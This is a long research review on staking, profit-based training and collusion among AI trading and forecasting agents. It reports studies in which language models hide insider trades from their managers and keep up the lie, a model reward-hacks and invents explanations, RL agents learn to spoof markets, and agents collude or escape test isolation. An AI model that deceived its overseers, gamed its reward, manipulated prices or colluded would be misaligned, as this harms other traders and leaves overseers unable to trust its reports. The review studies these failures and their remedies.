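Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, collected 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets that were active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. For each subnet, the researchers also calculated how strongly stake, reward and performance moved together, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical results were:

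| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that stake largely determines rewards and performance adds little. Validators' rewards do rise with stake, but this is unsurprising because the network pays them partly according to stake.

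The conclusion is less convincing for miners, because the reward formula in the paper's appendix includes the validators' stakes but not the miner's. A miner's stake and rewards could still rise together if successful miners keep their earnings as stake, and Maymin notes that miners and validators often reinvest what they earn. The correlation therefore doesn't show which one causes the other.

"Performance" in this study is a trust score that measures agreement among validators, so a miner could make excellent forecasts and still have a low score. Most subnets didn't involve forecasting. The study gives good evidence that a few wallets dominated Bittensor, but it doesn't show whether better forecasters earned more.

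The data stop the day before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens between subnets. Since November 2025, each subnet's share has depended on how much new stake it attracts, according to Maymin, who co-owns a project on the network. A forecasting subnet that is popular with investors can therefore pay its miners more, however accurate they are.

### Copies and extra accounts

Rewarding validators for agreement gives them a reason to copy. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who read other validators' published scores and submit similar ones without evaluating any miners. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, new validators are especially tempted because miners on some subnets ignore validators with little stake. This makes it hard for new validators to do the work that would attract stake from investors, but they can still show good returns by copying. Bittensor's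 remedy is to keep scores secret until it is too late to copy them, much as Foresight Arena does with forecasts.

Copying between miners is harder to detect. *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (Magableh, 2026) proposes a Bittensor subnet for predicting financial risks. Magableh admits that when one miner repeats another's forecast within the same time window, it looks the same as two miners reaching that forecast independently. Numerai's contribution score avoids this problem by paying little for anything the Meta Model already contains, whether or not the owner copied it.

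Whether an owner can earn more by running extra accounts depends on how the system uses stakes. On Numerai, an owner who splits 100 NMR between two identical models gets the same total weight and payout as before. On Synth, payments depend on scores alone. If ten equally good miners share the rewards, each gets 10%. An owner who adds a copy of her miner gets two of 11 shares, or 18%. Maymin reports that a subnet can have at most 256 participants, which limits how many copies an owner can add.

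CrunchDAO's *Numinous*, a contest that supplies forecasts to another Bittensor subnet, allows two models per player and pays only for the better one. SignalNet's *Payout System* cuts the score of the later submission when two from different users are more than 85% similar. This would also penalise someone who reached the same forecast independently but submitted it later.

Lui and Sun's proposal to limit the power of the rich has a similar weakness. They would cap each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed to control a typical subnet from 1–2% to about 20%. But they assumed that nobody would react to the cap, and a rich owner could get around it by splitting her tokens among many wallets.

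### What reaches the model

The stake is usually not part of the model's input. On Numerai, the owner sets it on a web page, separately from the predictions. In Numinous, which allows LLM agents, an agent receives a question, a description, a deadline and some background data, but the published format has no field for a stake. The prize money goes to the player. If an owner doubled her stake and changed nothing else, that should not affect a frozen model's forecasts.

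Having money at stake does give the owner reason to test the model more carefully before submitting, change its prompt, reduce its stake or withdraw the model. The combined forecast may then improve even if no individual model does, because owners put less money behind the models they trust least.

Numerai could check part of this by comparing staked and unstaked models, which it scores the same way. If the staked models did better, owners would seem to know which of their models to trust. But the comparison wouldn't show that staking made anyone work harder, because careful owners may be more likely to stake. To test whether staking has that effect, Numerai could randomly assign some owners larger gains and losses per token and see whether their later submissions improved.

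Testing whether a stake disciplines a model that can see it would require a different experiment. A researcher could give the same frozen model the same questions in many conversations, telling it each time that its owner had staked 1, 100 or 10,000 tokens. The amount would be chosen at random, and the rest of the prompt would stay the same. The stake would count as disciplining the model only if higher amounts led to more accurate forecasts or better choices about when to abstain. Forecasts closer to 0% or 100% would not count unless they also scored better.

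Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with real stakes. Todasco's coins and the chips in the poker study were fictional. The models in Alpha Arena traded real money, but no comparison group traded the same markets with pretend money.

Most of this research may not need real stakes. A prompt that mentions 1,000 real tokens can be identical to one that mentions 1,000 imaginary ones. Unless the model can look up the stake on the blockchain, it can't respond to the difference, so a cheap experiment with imaginary stakes should show how it would respond to real ones.

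## Can an agent trained on profit earn it without forecasting well?

The money an owner stakes on a model's forecasts rarely affects the model. A developer can change that by using profit as the training reward. Better forecasters should then earn more, but an agent can also profit from luck, extra risk, mistakes in the test or manipulation, and training reinforces those gains just as readily.

### The case for profit

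Profit is easy to measure, and nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues) scores simulated trading only on realised performance because scores from LLM judges vary too much on specialised tasks. Profit also depends on what happens in the world. An agent that buys a "Yes" share at 60 cents and holds it until the question resolves gets 100 cents or nothing, however persuasive its argument was. In a deep market, where many people are ready to trade large amounts near the current price, an agent would also find it hard to fake a gain by pushing the price up, because others will sell to anyone who overpays.

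Profit can work as a proper scoring rule if the agent sizes its bets by the Kelly rule and pays no fees. Suppose the market price implies a probability m and the agent's forecast is q. The agent's bankroll is multiplied by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. At a price of 60 cents and a forecast of 70%, the agent stakes a quarter of its bankroll and ends up with either 1.17 or 0.75 times what it had. The logarithm of the first factor is log q − log m, and the logarithm of the second is log(1 − q) − log(1 − m). In both cases, the bankroll's logarithmic growth equals the market's logarithmic loss minus the agent's. The agent therefore maximizes its average logarithmic growth by betting on its actual belief.

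Profit on fixed-size bets is much less informative. An agent that buys one share at 60 cents gains 40 cents or loses 60, whether its forecast was 61% or 99%. It can learn from this reward which side of the price to take, but it has no incentive to make its forecast any more accurate than that requires.

*Trading-R1* (2025) describes a training reward for stock recommendations that takes some account of confidence. The model chooses one of five grades, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and its reward depends on the grade and the share's performance relative to the market. The reward also includes a trading cost and a factor that scales the penalty for calls in the wrong direction. If that factor were 2, and rises and falls were equally large, a model should recommend buying only when it was more than 67% sure of a rise. Its recommendations would then reflect the penalty as well as its forecast.

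### Luck and risk

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns. After T years, the standard error of that average is the annual volatility divided by √T. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore S√T, where S is the annual Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they dismiss chance as an explanation. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of data to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years.

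Training usually compares results over much shorter periods. If two portfolios have equally volatile, independent returns and Sharpe ratios of 1 and 0, the better one comes out ahead over ten trading days only about 56% of the time. An algorithm that reinforced the winner would therefore reinforce the wrong portfolio in about 44% of comparisons. The difference would reach a t-statistic of 2 only after about 200 separate ten-day periods, or eight years of data.

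Trying many strategies and keeping the best makes luck even harder to rule out. If a developer tests 100 worthless strategies for a year, the best will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. *MadEvolve* (2026) studies this problem in a system where a language model repeatedly proposes changes to a trading program, tests them and builds on the results. The version that changed both the program's inputs and its trading rules had the highest Sharpe ratio on new data, so the search had found something useful. But it also had the largest gap between its profit on the data used for selection and its profit on the final test, because luck had inflated the first figure.

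An agent can also earn more by taking more risk. If the market rises by 10%, shares that usually move twice as much as the market will rise by about 20%. An agent that holds them seems to have beaten the market by about 10 points without forecasting anything. Rewarding the agent for that difference trains it to buy volatile shares, and the larger losses this exposes it to may not appear until the market falls.

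### A language model trained on returns

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the returns of Chinese shares between July 2024 and June 2025. For each trading day, the model read news, price trends and interviews, plus an instruction to follow one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. It then wrote out its reasoning and picked shares. Its reward was how far its picks beat the main Chinese share index over the next ten days, after trading costs. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using eight answers to each prompt.

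The researchers tested the model on the next four months of Chinese data, and on US shares from the same four months, which it had never trained on:

| | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | n/a | 10.4% | 2.42 | n/a |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 2.18 | 6.9% |
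| Model trained on profit | 37.6% | 3.03 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 1.71 | 14.1% |

Training on profit alone raised returns in China but made the model's explanations far less reliable. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. They say the model memorised which shares had done well during training, kept picking them and invented reasons for its choices.

The large increase in hallucinations doesn't prove that the model had memorised past winners. The reward depended only on the shares it picked, so nothing in training kept its explanations accurate, and it could have picked good shares for reasons that its text doesn't mention. The lower US return fits the memorisation account better, since knowing past winners in China would be little help in picking US shares. However, the untrained model's US return had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, about the same as the fall after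 training, so the fall could be due to chance.

The higher return in China doesn't show that the model forecast well, either. Both versions of the model made more money than the index but had lower Sharpe ratios, so they earned less for the risk they took. An investor who borrowed to hold twice the index would have made about 36% before interest, almost as much as the trained model, and her worst fall would have been about 8%, compared with 11% for the model. The test also lasted only four months, and over that period even the index's higher Sharpe ratio of 3.31 gives a t-statistic of only 1.9.

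The model also had less training data than it might seem. A year contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods. The 15 investment styles add examples, but they share the same news and market movements.

The training divided rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. This step had pushed Turtel and colleagues' forecaster towards certainty. For a trader, it can favour portfolios with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Suppose portfolio A beats portfolio B by 1 point nine times out of ten and trails it by 15 points the tenth time. A does worse by 0.6 points on average, but training can still favour it because it wins more often. Groups of eight should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

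### Mistakes in the test

Most trading agents train on past data, and some of their profits may come from mistakes in how researchers reconstruct the past. If a language model's training text includes news from August, its trades on July's prices may partly reflect memory of what happened next. Sun and colleagues chose their test period to avoid this, which is one reason it was so short. The input can also accidentally include later information. For example, a news summary stamped 9 a.m. but written that evening might mention a price jump at noon.

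Simulators can also offer prices that no real trader would get. Suppose buyers bid 48 cents for a contract, sellers ask 52, and the last traded price bounces between the two. If a simulator fills every order at the last price, an agent can buy at 48 and sell at 52, gaining 4 cents each time. In the real market, an agent trading immediately would have to buy at 52 and sell at 48, losing 4 cents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning can exploit such flaws in simulators and then fail catastrophically on new data.

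Even in a sound simulator, a profit score may not show whether an agent used the information it received. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on cryptocurrency trading under four progressively manipulated versions of the market. Seven models scored about 33 each time, varying by less than a point, which suggests they followed a fixed strategy. Extra thinking time raised scores for finding financial information by 26 points but trading scores by only 0.3. The researchers conclude that the models didn't adapt to the market. A stable score isn't always a bad sign, though, because ignoring a manipulated price can be sensible.

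### Moving the price

An agent's own trades can move the price, especially in a thin market, where few people are ready to trade. Suppose a share trades at 10 and an agent buys 100 of them, gradually pushing the price up to 11. It pays an average of 10.50 per share, or 1,050 in total. If the developer values the shares at the last price, they are worth 1,100 and the agent has a paper gain of 50. If the agent then sold the shares and pushed the price back down in the same way, it would get 1,050 for them, leaving it with no gain before fees and a loss after them.

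The developer can avoid rewarding such paper gains by counting only completed sales, but this works only if buying and selling move the price by similar amounts. When they don't, an agent may be able to profit from a round trip, in which it starts and ends with no shares. In a prediction market, the developer can instead wait until the question resolves, though an agent that can affect the event may then have a reason to do so.

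*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a learning agent would find such an opportunity. In the simulated market, the lasting effect of a trade grows more slowly than its size, so several small purchases raise the price more than one large sale of the same total lowers it. The agent was a small neural network, not a language model. Its only inputs were the time, the price and its current holding, and it had to end each episode with no shares. The researchers trained it on 500 episodes and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

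They compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct equations for the market but had to estimate the numbers in them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. Another method knew the numbers too. The table shows the average cash gain per round trip, in ten-thousandths of a currency unit:

| Method | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
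| Equations known, numbers estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Equations known, numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Equations and numbers both known | 48 | 25 | 23 |

The learning agent's gains were statistically significant at medium and low volatility. It did better than the conventional method at every level when both had the same amount of data, but at low volatility the conventional method did better if given ten times as much. At high volatility, which was based on Microsoft's share price, the agent's gain could easily have been chance, and even the method with full information about the market made no significant profit. Noise can therefore hide a manipulative strategy from a learning agent, just as it can hide a good forecast.

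The reward formula, rather than the pursuit of profit, may have led the agent to its strategy. As printed in the paper, the reward at each step adds the value of any shares bought, even though buying them costs money. This gives the agent an immediate reason to buy, and it must then sell because it has to finish with no shares. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The test measured actual cash, however, so the trained strategy was profitable in the simulation.

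### Learning to spoof

Some traders move prices by spoofing, which means placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand and cancelling them before anyone can accept. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) asked when spoofing would be the best policy for a trader who wants a portfolio to grow quickly. Their simulated trader had manipulation available as a ready-made action, so it only had to learn when to use it.

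In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether an agent would learn to spoof by combining ordinary actions. He built a simulated market with about 1,000 traders, including ten that predicted short-term price movements from the orders waiting in the market. His agent could buy, sell, wait, offer to buy at slightly below the current price, or cancel its offers. Its reward was the profit it realised, minus a small cost for each request it sent to the exchange. Before training it, Byrd used hand-written programs to check that both honest trading and spoofing could make money with these actions.

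Byrd also trained a detector on examples from a hand-written spoofing program. It scores any sequence of 20 order actions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sequences that look more like spoofing. When the learning agent couldn't place passive offers or cancel orders, it earned an average of $405 a day and its detector score was practically zero. With all the actions available, it earned $61,764 a day in the version he used for his main comparison. Its average detector score was 0.755 across the order sizes he tested.

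The agent's gains came mainly from the traders that used unfilled orders to predict prices. It made their forecasts worse and so earned far more than it could by trading honestly. The size of the gain may not carry over to real markets, because the simulated traders followed simple rules and real firms might learn to ignore misleading orders.

US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, and under official guidance reckless trading doesn't qualify. Byrd suggested in 2022 that spoofing by an agent might therefore not break the law if the agent's owner never intended it.

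### Pressure to make money

A prompt that demands profit might also lead a frozen model to break rules. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested this with GPT-4 in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. The model played an investment manager under pressure to perform and received a secret tip about a merger. It traded on the tip and hid the source from its own manager, although the prompt hadn't told it to lie. Insider trading differs from the other failures because the tip improves the agent's forecast, and the trade would count as a success if profit were the only measure.

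GPT-4 is now an old model, but other researchers have rerun versions of the experiment. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families under five kinds of pressure, with instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless. A single agent traded on the tip in 35% of runs. When it did, it hid the reason from its manager 91% of the time and nearly always kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. Instructions that put more weight on profit generally led to more insider trades.

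Teams of three agents traded on the tip in 68% of runs. Under what the researchers call existential pressure, the figure was 96%, compared with 42% for single agents. But one team member had the job of passing on relevant public and private market signals. That role may have suggested that the team was supposed to use the tip, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working together. (Whether agents with separate profits would cooperate to keep prices high is a different question.)

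*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The study told each model that it had traded on a tip and, before the model answered, measured how strongly it favoured denying this. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when its manager didn't know about the tip than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Both models therefore responded to whether a denial could mislead anyone.

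Shkolnikov also added a line telling the model to maximise quarterly returns. With positively worded questions, this raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the gains and by 3 points when hiding it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model pursuing higher returns should have become less willing to hide the tip when doing so cost money. This supports the view that models respond more to a prompt's wording than to its payoff, although the payoff may have had some effect, since the increases were smaller when hiding the tip forfeited the gains. The result is tentative because Shkolnikov's checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below his own standard.

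He also argues that the 2023 experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had developed a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt gave the model its role and goal. This distinction matters less to the firm's manager, who receives a false report either way.

Pressure can also change how much a model trades. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a bank's silver trader in a simulation based on a real court case. Memos from management either reported a $4 million loss and threatened to close the desk, or reported a $4 million profit and promised expansion. The memos raised trading volume 10- to 19-fold, but they didn't make the model more likely to comply with another bank's requests to manipulate the price. More trading isn't evidence of better forecasts, and it increases fees.

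None of these replications tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so we don't know how often those would trade on a tip. Shkolnikov mentions a recent incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and compromised other organisations' systems. It shows that current models can break important limits while pursuing an assigned goal, but it didn't involve trading or a promise of profit.

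### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to take away the actions that make manipulation possible. Byrd's restricted agent, which couldn't spoof, earned $405 a day, not far below the $517 earned by his hand-written honest program. That was less than 1% of the unrestricted agent's profit, but most of the unrestricted agent's profit had come from spoofing. A real trading firm might find this restriction too costly, because honest traders also cancel orders when the news changes.

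Byrd tried two less drastic methods. The first multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so that a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The second left the reward alone but made the agent less likely to choose an action if that action would make its recent orders look like spoofing. The first agent earned about $20,000 a day and the second about $22,000, each roughly a third of what the unrestricted agent made. Their detector scores fell to 0.07 and 0.04, respectively.

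Byrd concludes that these agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the other traders' losses raise some doubt. The traders that relied on waiting orders lost about $85,000 a day on average with either method, compared with less than $2,000 against the honest program. The agents may have misled these traders in ways the detector didn't recognise. The detector had learned from a single hand-written strategy, and training against it rewards any profitable behaviour that it misses. Byrd acknowledges that his methods can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises.

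Sun and colleagues tried to make their share-picking model give honest reasons for its picks. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the news supported the reasoning and the picks, and whether the picks followed from the reasoning. They multiplied the profit by this score, which backfired when the picks lost money. A loss of 4 points counted as 3.6 with a score of 0.9, but as only 0.8 with a score of 0.2, so the model could reduce the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. Its average score was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones.

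The researchers fixed this by multiplying losses by 2 minus the score, so the same loss counts as 4.4 with good reasoning and 7.2 with bad reasoning. They multiplied gains by 0.5 plus the score. With this reward, the hallucination rate fell to 0.1% on Chinese shares and 8.0% on US shares. The US return was 15.3%, higher than after training on profit alone but slightly below the untrained model's 16.9%. A simpler version that added a fixed bonus for good reasoning had the highest return in China (39.4%) and the lowest in the US (11.4%).

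The check made the explanations more reliable, but Sun and colleagues did not show that it improved the forecasts. It also requires a second model to read about 10,000 tokens for every evaluation. Because the first model is trained to get the second's approval, it might eventually learn to fool it. The researchers stopped training before the model fully converged and say this remains an open question.

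Onyame and colleagues trained their models to be generally more honest, using examples unrelated to insider trading. They first taught each model to admit to harmful instructions and past lies. They then had it write new answers and trained it to match the word probabilities of a small model that had already had the honesty training. The share of runs in which an agent traded on an insider tip and kept hiding it fell from 31% to 6% for single agents, and from 62% to 15% for teams. The training did little harm to general ability. On maths, science and general knowledge tests, 11 of 21 scores changed by no more than a percentage point, and the largest drop was 3.2 points. The researchers didn't measure whether the training changed the models' forecasts or their profits from legal trades.

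A developer could also train the model on a proper score for its forecasts and leave the trading to ordinary code. The model would then get no extra reward for moving a price or taking more risk, but it wouldn't learn when a trade is worth its cost. None of these studies trained one model on profit and another on forecast accuracy with the same data, so they don't show how much profit a developer would give up this way.

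## Do trading agents that each seek profit learn to collude?

A trading agent can profit on its own by spoofing or pushing up a price. Several traders can also earn more if they all trade less aggressively. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means that firms or traders benefit from keeping prices or trading away from the competitive level without any agreement to do so. It matters for forecasting because prices then reflect less of what traders know.

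### Why holding back pays

Suppose two traders learn that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit either trader buys raises the price both pay for all their units by 10 cents. If each buys 40 units, the price rises by $8 and each earns 40 × $4 = $160. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If each buys only 30 units, the price rises by $6 and each earns 30 × $6 = $180.

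But each trader can then gain by cheating. If one buys 45 units while the other still buys 30, the price rises by $7.50. The cheater earns $202.50 and the other trader only $135. Restraint lasts only if something deters cheating, such as the threat of punishment. If both go back to buying 40 units for the next two rounds, the cheater gains $22.50 at first but then loses $40 in later profits.

The price is also less accurate when both traders hold back. It ends up $6 below the asset's value, compared with $4 below in the competitive outcome.

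### Two ways that learning traders end up holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether simple learning programs would reach this outcome by themselves. The programs trade using Q-learning. Each keeps a table of the estimated profit for every order size in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade. It usually chooses the order size with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues.

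In the main simulations, two of these programs receive the asset's true value before each round, along with the previous round's price and value. They don't receive each other's orders. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and buy whenever the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price.

The programs earned more than competitive profits across a wide range of markets, but for different reasons:

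| Market | What keeps trading low | What happens after one program trades more |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, many investors who ignore news | Punishment | Both trade aggressively for about two rounds |
| A lot of noise, many investors who ignore news | Learning bias | The other program doesn't react |
| Few investors who ignore news, any amount of noise | Learning bias | The other program doesn't react |

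The programs can punish large orders only if the price shows whether everyone placed small ones. Early in training, large orders do well against a rival that is trading at random. Once both programs place large orders, their profits fall. They experiment occasionally, and learn that small orders earn more after rounds when the price moved only moderately. When both place small orders, the price again moves only moderately, so they continue. After a big price movement, large orders still have the highest entries in the table, so the programs place them, which works as the punishment.

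To check this, Dou and colleagues moved the price unexpectedly with an extra random order. The programs did not react to a very small shock, but they traded about equally aggressively after each of three larger ones, as a rule with a fixed trigger would. In this market, their profits had been about 10% higher than under competition, which was about 75% of the way to the profits of a perfect cartel. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the previous price from the programs.

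The learning bias arises because the programs never correct for bad luck. A large order can lose a lot of money if noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The program then lowers its entry for that order and stops choosing it, so the entry stays too low. A lucky gain has less lasting effect because the program repeats the order and soon learns its real value. Noise affects large orders more, so both programs end up favouring small ones, and each benefits from the other's small orders. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

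In both cases, more collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so a trade of a given size moved the price further. Noise weakened punishment by hiding what the rival had done, but strengthened the learning bias by making large orders look worse.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The researchers define collusion by behaviour instead: the traders earn more than competitive profits, and any of them could gain briefly by trading more, at the others' expense. They accept that the learning bias may not count under an earlier definition. The name makes no difference to the people on the other side of these trades, but the cause matters to anyone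 who wants to stop the behaviour. Hiding past prices would prevent the punishment, but it wouldn't correct a learning bias.

### Does anyone punish a cheat?

Language models learn differently from a program that fills in a table. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small open models with GRPO in two simulated markets. The first was a trading market like the one above. In the second, two firms set prices for competing products. The reward was the model's own profit, including profits in later rounds.

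High profits alone can't show whether agents punish cheating, so the researchers tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, with every agent's history and the same random numbers, and forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single round. If its rival then acted the same way in both versions, the rival wasn't punishing the cheating.

In the pricing market, they trained Qwen3-0.6B against three kinds of rival. The first was a copy of itself. The second, called tit-for-tat, repeated whatever price the model had last charged. The third was a cheater that undercut the most profitable joint price by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds, unless the model fought a costly price war to deter it. The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. These are the results from the first training run with each rival:

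| Model | Profit (competitive level = 1) | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.13 | None |
| Trained against itself | about 1.05 | None |
| Trained against tit-for-tat | 1.50 | None |
| Trained against the cheater | 1.49 | Matches the cut in full |

The untrained model set prices far above what even a cartel would charge and earned very little. Training it against itself lowered prices to about the competitive level, but the model had only learned to add a fixed amount to its costs.

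The last two models earned almost the same profits with different strategies. The model trained against tit-for-tat learned that low prices earn less, but it never learned how to respond to a price cut because tit-for-tat never cuts first. Two copies of it kept prices high, although either could have gained by undercutting the other. Two copies of the model trained against the cheater matched each other's cuts, so a 10% cut lost money. All of these models were rewarded for profit, so the difference came from the rivals they trained against.

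Even this punishment was weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable. None of the language models learned to use the price war without help, although it would have earned more than matching the cheater's cuts. In each of the nine runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. When the researchers forced a price war at one in ten opportunities, the model learned to use it, but mostly in situations like those where they had forced it.

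Language models trained in the trading market did not learn to punish each other. One model learned to order exactly the value stated in its prompt. In a market with a lot of random trading, this earned it 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would make. But it ignored its rival and traded the same way when it was alone. Q-learning programs also held back in this market without effectively punishing each other, mainly because of the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had described. Dou and colleagues' theory predicts this, since the market Tran and Yu describe has no investors who ignore news.

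The researchers also tested 13 language models that had only a prompt. No model punished a rival in the trading market unless the prompt told it to. In the pricing market, GPT-5.2 matched 10% cuts, but prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models did so in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. A trading agent's stated plans are therefore poor evidence of collusion.

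The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and training lasted at most a few hundred steps. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might discover strategies that these models never tried.

### Sellers who can talk, and a threat from the boss

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), the researchers varied the agents' prompts and what the agents could do, without changing the underlying models. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The researchers prompted every agent to make as much profit as possible for its company. In most sessions, the sellers could send each other a message every round.

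| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages and a threat from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| GPT-4.1, varied buyers | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet, varied buyers | $89.37 | $638 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, varied buyers | $88.63 | $536 |

Sellers who could communicate asked for higher and more similar prices, and another model that read their reasoning found more signs of coordination. Their average sale price was $2.81 higher, but with ten sessions in each condition, the confidence intervals overlap. Their profits were no higher because they made fewer sales. Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers than GPT-4.1 sellers, but the differences in the two models' average prices and profits were also within the margin of error.

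The threat had a much larger effect on prices. In a message, the CEO said that buyers needed the metal, stocks were limited and management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades. The CEO also warned that any seller that failed to keep healthy profit margins would be "decommissioned". The average price rose from $90.52 to $96.26, and this time the confidence intervals were far apart.

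The result fits the view that a stated payoff can change what a frozen model does. A seller judged on its average price has a reason to refuse an offer of $85, even if accepting it would earn $5. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers made roughly 43 sales without the threat and 23 with it, so they may have pursued the new measure at the expense of the profit they were supposed to maximise. But the message also said that stocks were limited and buyers needed the metal, which are ordinary reasons to charge more. A better test would keep the threat and change only the measure, for example from average price to total profit.

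It is also unclear how much of the increase was collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five sellers willing to accept $80 and five buyers willing to pay $100, any price in between could clear the market. The sellers could also have pushed the price to $96 by each independently bargaining harder. Forcing one seller to undercut the rest would have helped show whether the sellers were enforcing a common price.

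Oversight of the sellers' messages reduced coordination and prices, but not when the CEO's threat was also in the prompt.

### Making the same mistake without colluding

Trading agents can also act alike because they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens, with a focus on preference training. In this method, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. It is commonly used to make chatbots more helpful, and the reward is unrelated to forecasting.

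The researchers had copies of a model bet on questions with two possible answers. They measured how closely the errors of any two agents matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always get the same questions wrong. Across four small open models, the average was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models.

Averaging many forecasts works best when their errors cancel out. With N agents and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is about

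N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten copies of one model with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10/7.12, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten different models with a correlation of 0.40 would be worth about 2.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the number of independent forecasters they are worth can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 for copies of one model. In the simulated markets, 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

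To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared Tulu 3 models saved before and after preference training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. Preference training therefore made its mistakes rarer but more alike, which helps someone who uses one copy more than someone who averages many.

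The correlations may be lower in real prediction markets. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, which models are likely to share because they learn from similar text. Some questions are also harder than others, so even unrelated forecasters would tend to miss the same ones.

Agents can place similar bets without a shared strategy. Suppose ten copies of a model read the same misleading article and each concludes that an event has an 80% chance, when the true chance is 60%. If the price is 65 cents, they will all buy and push it towards 80. Each copy would have made the same bet without the other nine. In tacit collusion, by contrast, traders who know the value move the price too little. The learning bias that Dou and colleagues found resembles both, since the traders hold back as a cartel would, but only because they have made the same mistake.

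People who rely on the same AI models can also make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that a large crowd of human forecasters could end up with only as many independent opinions as there are major models, perhaps three to five.

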